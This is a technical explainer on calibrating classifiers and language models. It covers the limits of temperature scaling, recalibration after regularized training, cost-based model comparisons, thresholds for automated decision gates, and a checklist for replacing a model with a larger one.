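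A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between subgroups, because it applies the same scaling to every case. Testing all the subgroups together can hide these differences. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, fitted a temperature for each of four text classification tasks. After scaling, the System One models had ECEs between 0.031 and 0.105 on the individual tasks, but between 0.026 and 0.038 when the tasks were combined, because overconfidence on some tasks cancelled underconfidence on others.

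Temperature scaling also can't supply information that the logits lack. One small model in the same study, the multilingual version of Laya, was right on 34.9% of its decisions about business workflows, while a rule that ignored the input would have been right on 47.0%. Scaling lowered the model's ECE from 0.279 to 0.044, mainly by moving the probabilities of the classes closer to equal. The scaled probabilities show that the model is unreliable, but they don't help to identify which of its decisions are right.

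### Regularized networks are harder to recalibrate

Training methods that limit confidence can make a network look better calibrated than one trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, yet leave it worse calibrated after both are recalibrated. Wang and colleagues compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, a penalty on the L1 norm of the logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to training cases the network already classifies confidently. They trained each network five times and then applied temperature scaling. The table gives the average ECE before and after scaling.

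| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.4% → 1.0% | 19.5% → 1.4% | 20.8% → 3.1% |
| Label smoothing | 2.7% → 2.5% | 2.3% → 1.4% | 5.9% → 5.2% |
| L1 penalty | 2.9% → 2.7% | 8.1% → 3.9% | 13.3% → 2.7% |
| Focal loss | 3.0% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.1% | 3.8% → 3.8% |

Before scaling, cross-entropy gave the highest ECE on every dataset. After scaling, it gave the lowest, except that the L1 penalty did better on 20 Newsgroups, a set of discussion posts, and label smoothing was practically level with it on CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy also went from the highest ECE to the lowest on a fourth dataset, which contains pictures of house numbers.

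Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the logits. They judged how hard a picture was by when in training a network learned to classify it correctly. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed between easy and hard pictures. With label smoothing or the L1 penalty, they fell in a narrow range and were similar for easy and hard pictures. Dividing the logits by T can widen or narrow this range, but it can't restore the difference between easy and hard pictures.

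The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives because Wang and colleagues set the strength of each one to give the lowest ECE before scaling. Stronger label smoothing made the ECE after scaling worse, so a weaker setting might have done better. Still, Minderer and colleagues found the same pattern for label smoothing on ImageNet. A developer with labelled data for recalibration should therefore compare networks after recalibrating them, while one without such data may be better off with a regularized network.

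### Choosing between a larger and a smaller network

Minderer and colleagues asked whether users should prefer a more accurate network or a better calibrated one. In their cost model, the user abstains on the least confident cases at a fixed cost per case, and pays a larger cost for each error among the rest. The average cost is

(share abstained) × (cost of abstaining) + (share accepted and wrong) × (cost of an error).

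In a comparison of two BiT networks, one with 936 million parameters and one with 25.5 million, the larger network's error rate was lower by 0.08 and the smaller network's ECE was lower by 0.009. At every abstention rate up to 70%, the larger network had a lower total penalty, whatever the relative penalty for an error. The more accurate network also did better in most comparisons in other families. It usually did better even in a pair where the differences were equal, with one network's error rate lower by 0.03 and the other's ECE lower by 0.03. The few exceptions occurred at very high abstention rates.

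Both networks abstain at the same rate in this comparison, so their abstention costs are equal, and the one with fewer errors among its accepted cases has the lower total cost. The number of errors depends on the network's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks the cases, but not on whether predictions at 0.95 are right 95% of the time. The result therefore applies to a clinic whose physicians review a fixed share of cases. It may not apply to a clinic that accepts every case above a fixed confidence, as these two invented networks show. A review again costs 1, an error costs 10, and the threshold is 0.90.

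| Network | Cases | Confidence | Accuracy | Decision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 0.97 | 97% | Accept | 18 |
| Small | 40 | 0.55 | 55% | Review | 40 |
| Large | 60 | 0.99 | 98% | Accept | 12 |
| Large | 30 | 0.93 | 80% | Accept | 60 |
| Large | 10 | 0.60 | 52% | Review | 10 |

The large network is right on 88% of the cases and the small one on 80%, but the large one costs 82 and the small one 58. If the clinic instead reviewed the 40 least confident cases for each network, the large one would cost 52. Recalibrating the large network also reduces its cost to 52, without changing the 0.90 threshold. With two classes, its best temperature T is about 1.42, which lowers confidences of 0.93 to 0.86 and 0.99 to 0.96. The 30 doubtful cases then fall below the threshold and go to review.

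The more accurate network is therefore usually the better choice for someone who can recalibrate it. But it may lose its advantage if its confidence scores are worse at separating mistakes from correct predictions and the clinic reviews many cases. In the XCiT family of image transformers, accuracy improved but this separation got worse as the networks grew.

### A test on automated decisions

Rafe and Das tested what they call decision gates, where software acts on a model's answer without a person checking it. For example, a program might decide whether to pay an invoice or which of 150 handlers should receive a customer's request. The tests included 2,000 workflow decisions with two to five options each, and 600 requests with 150 options. The models included two sizes of Kev, an open model that returns a probability for each option. Its developer ships each size with a stored temperature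 of about 2.3.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE, stored T | ECE, T = 1 | ECE, refitted T | Accepted at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows | Kev-0.8B | 45.1% | 0.060 | 0.161 | 0.070 | 2% |
| Workflows | Kev-9B | 71.2% | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.047 | 12% |
| Requests | Kev-0.8B | 68.5% | 0.254 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 22% |
| Requests | Kev-9B | 85.0% | 0.377 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 61% |

The larger model had the higher ECE on both tasks with the stored temperatures, but the lower ECE with a temperature fitted to each task. It could also handle a larger share of the decisions at an error rate of 5%. Running it on the workflows cost about six times as much, but still less than two cents per thousand decisions, so the price of human review would matter far more.

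The stored temperature distorted the probabilities most for the requests because they had so many options. Suppose the top option's logit exceeds every other by 8. With five options, a temperature of 2.3 lowers its probability from nearly 1 to 0.89. With 150 options, the same temperature lowers it from 0.95 to 0.18, because the small probabilities of the 149 other options add up. A temperature can therefore become unsuitable when someone adds options to a menu, even if the model stays the same.

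Thresholds did not transfer between tasks either. Rafe and Das chose them on held-out data to give an error rate of 5%. Jev, a commercial model of undisclosed size, could then answer 93% of the requests, with 4.9% errors, but only 17% of the workflow decisions, with 5.8% errors. (A language model produced the reference answers for the workflows, so an "error" there means a disagreement with that model.)

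Choosing a threshold this way gives no guarantee for new cases. Rafe and Das also used a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which starts with 50 possible thresholds and picks the lowest one for which a statistical test rules out an error rate above 5%, after allowing for the number of thresholds tested. With 90% certainty, the error rate on new cases of the same kind stays at or below 5%. With this method, Jev could answer only 53% of the requests, and its actual error rate on them was 0.9%.

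Even with a well-chosen threshold, the models still answered some requests that fitted none of the 150 options. With the ordinary held-out threshold, Jev assigned 31% of these requests to a handler. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5%. Kev-9B answered only 1.5% of them, but it also answered far fewer valid requests.

Larger models were not always more accurate. DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with under half a billion parameters, got 79% of the workflow decisions right after training on labelled examples of the task. Gemma 4, a general language model with 31 billion parameters, got 74% right without such training.

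A small model can also answer the requests it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger one. In one test, a model with 1.9 billion parameters passed 30% of requests to Gemma 4. The combination was right 94.2% of the time, the same as Gemma 4 alone, at 37% of the cost. However, the small model's developers had built it on a model trained on this benchmark. Kev-9B, which lacked that advantage, had to pass along 74% of the requests and saved very little.

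### Checks before switching to a larger model

A temperature and a threshold belong to one model and one task. Anyone who replaces a classifier with a larger one should repeat the following checks, even if the new model is clearly more accurate:

1. Collect recent labelled cases from the place where the model will work, and run both models on them. Don't carry over the old temperature or threshold.
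2. Fit a new temperature for the larger model on half of the cases. On the other half, compare the two models' accuracy, NLL, and average confidence minus accuracy, both before and after scaling.
3. Examine the cases just above the threshold separately, since a small error in confidence is most likely to change the decision there. Showing with 95% certainty that fewer than 10% of these predictions are wrong takes at least 29 cases if the model gets all of them right, and 46 if it gets one wrong.
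4. Calculate the total cost of errors and reviews for each model. An overconfident model sends fewer cases to review, which can look like a saving until someone counts the errors.
5. Repeat the comparison for important subgroups, such as patients with a particular medical history. If a group needs a different correction and has enough labelled cases, fit a separate temperature for it.
6. Include inputs that the model should not answer, such as unreadable scans or requests that fit none of the options, and count how many it accepts.
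7. After the switch, keep sending a random sample of the accepted cases to a person. Otherwise, errors made with high confidence may never come to light.
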